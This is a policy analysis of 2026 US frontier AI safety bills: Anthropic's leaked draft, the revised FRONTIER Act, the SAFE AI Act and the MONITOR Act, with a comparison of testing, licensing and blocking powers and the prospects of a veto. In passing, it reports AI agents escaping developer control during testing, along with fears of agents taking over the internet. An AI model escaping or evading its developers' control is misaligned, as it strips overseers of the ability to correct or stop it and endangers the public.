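In October the press learned that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. Under the terms described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

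Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Hashim thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety. Bores also criticized the draft, even though Public First, a network backed by Anthropic, had spent about $15 million supporting him.

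The criticism was fair about the draft but gave the FRONTIER Act slightly too much credit. The July bill used nearly the same thresholds for harm, also required the danger to be imminent, and made its emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on those grounds. It did cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones, and it let officials halt a model's development.

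Anthropic defended its proposals as "sensible policies" that it had been promoting openly since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said within days that it would revise the draft. Amodei's second essay, six weeks later, did not limit the power to block models to cases of imminent danger. Advocates had more influence over Anthropic than over companies that never claimed to put safety first, because Anthropic's reputation depends partly on what advocates think of it.

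### The November version and its competitors

According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, sixteen days after the election, with the full text to follow. The new version lets states keep and pass stricter laws. Less than six months earlier, the bill would have suspended every state law on AI development, and an intermediate version would have overridden state laws on three subjects.

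The election probably helped, because once Democrats knew they would control Congress, they had less need to offer Republicans preemption in exchange for support. But it can't be the whole reason. The first narrowing came in July, before any general election result, and Trahan's staff must have begun the second revision before the votes were counted. The break-ins had also made strong state laws easier to defend, and California's governor was already asking for stricter ones.

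Two other bills took the same approach to the states. Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's release. Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

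Schiff had written in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that he had been hearing for years about the existential threat to humankind. Advocates evidently had access to him for a long time, but his bill on frontier development came only after agents had escaped.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up regular evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

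| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Models must meet standards set by government | Developers need a licence for advanced models |
| Power to block a model | Government can block dangerous models | Commerce Secretary can block release, with emergency powers to halt a model | No release without approval |
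| Sponsors | Democrat; talks with Obernolte continue | Two Democrats and a Republican | Democrat |

The MONITOR Act requires a company to get government approval before releasing a model, whereas an emergency power like the one in July's FRONTIER Act lets the company release it unless officials act in time to stop it. Hashim and colleagues regard Schiff's licensing system as a formal version of what the Trump administration was already doing.

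They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, which matters because OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, before any release. Its ambitious liability rule would make a developer responsible if its model did something the developer never intended and harmed an outsider. A company like Hugging Face could then seek compensation without relying on ordinary negligence law.

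The SAFE AI Act is also the first federal bill to directly address the pace of AI development. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require meaningful human oversight of research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Such limits were being proposed in open letters a year earlier and are now in a bill that a committee can amend, though only one of its three sponsors is a Republican.

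The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is its timetable. The emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of the other duties would start only after 18 months. July's FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write its main rules. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in the spring of 2027, companies would not have to comply with most of it until the autumn of 2028. That is about a year after the latest date by which Amodei feared that agents could take over the internet.

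### What a veto would mean

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no progress beyond committee for the July FRONTIER Act. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January lapses, and its sponsors must start again. On the scale of influence, the three bills count as public statements, although unusually detailed ones.

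From January, Democrats can schedule hearings and votes themselves. Their leaders have shown interest in governing frontier AI, and in October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for doing so (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). But a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

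Congress can override a Trump veto only with two thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need many Republican votes to reach that. In Trump's first term, Congress overrode one of his ten vetoes, on the annual defence bill, which members of both parties strongly supported. Attaching AI rules to a bill like that may therefore work better than trying to pass them alone.

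A veto is not certain, since Trump signed the White House accord within a month of calling the danger a hoax. He might accept testing requirements in exchange for the preemption he has long wanted. Obernolte and Trahan offered roughly that bargain in June.

Advocates would then have to choose between a weaker law that Trump would sign, which might take effect in 2027, and a stronger one that might have to wait for a new president in January 2029, with the states acting alone until then. The November bills protect the state laws that advocates worked for, but they dropped preemption, the main thing that Republicans and the industry stood to gain. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the new one.

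More Republican support for AI safeguards could change the political incentives. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, has argued in Transformer that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards if it wants to win in 2028. Transformer predicts that super PACs will spend far more on AI in that election than they did in the midterms.
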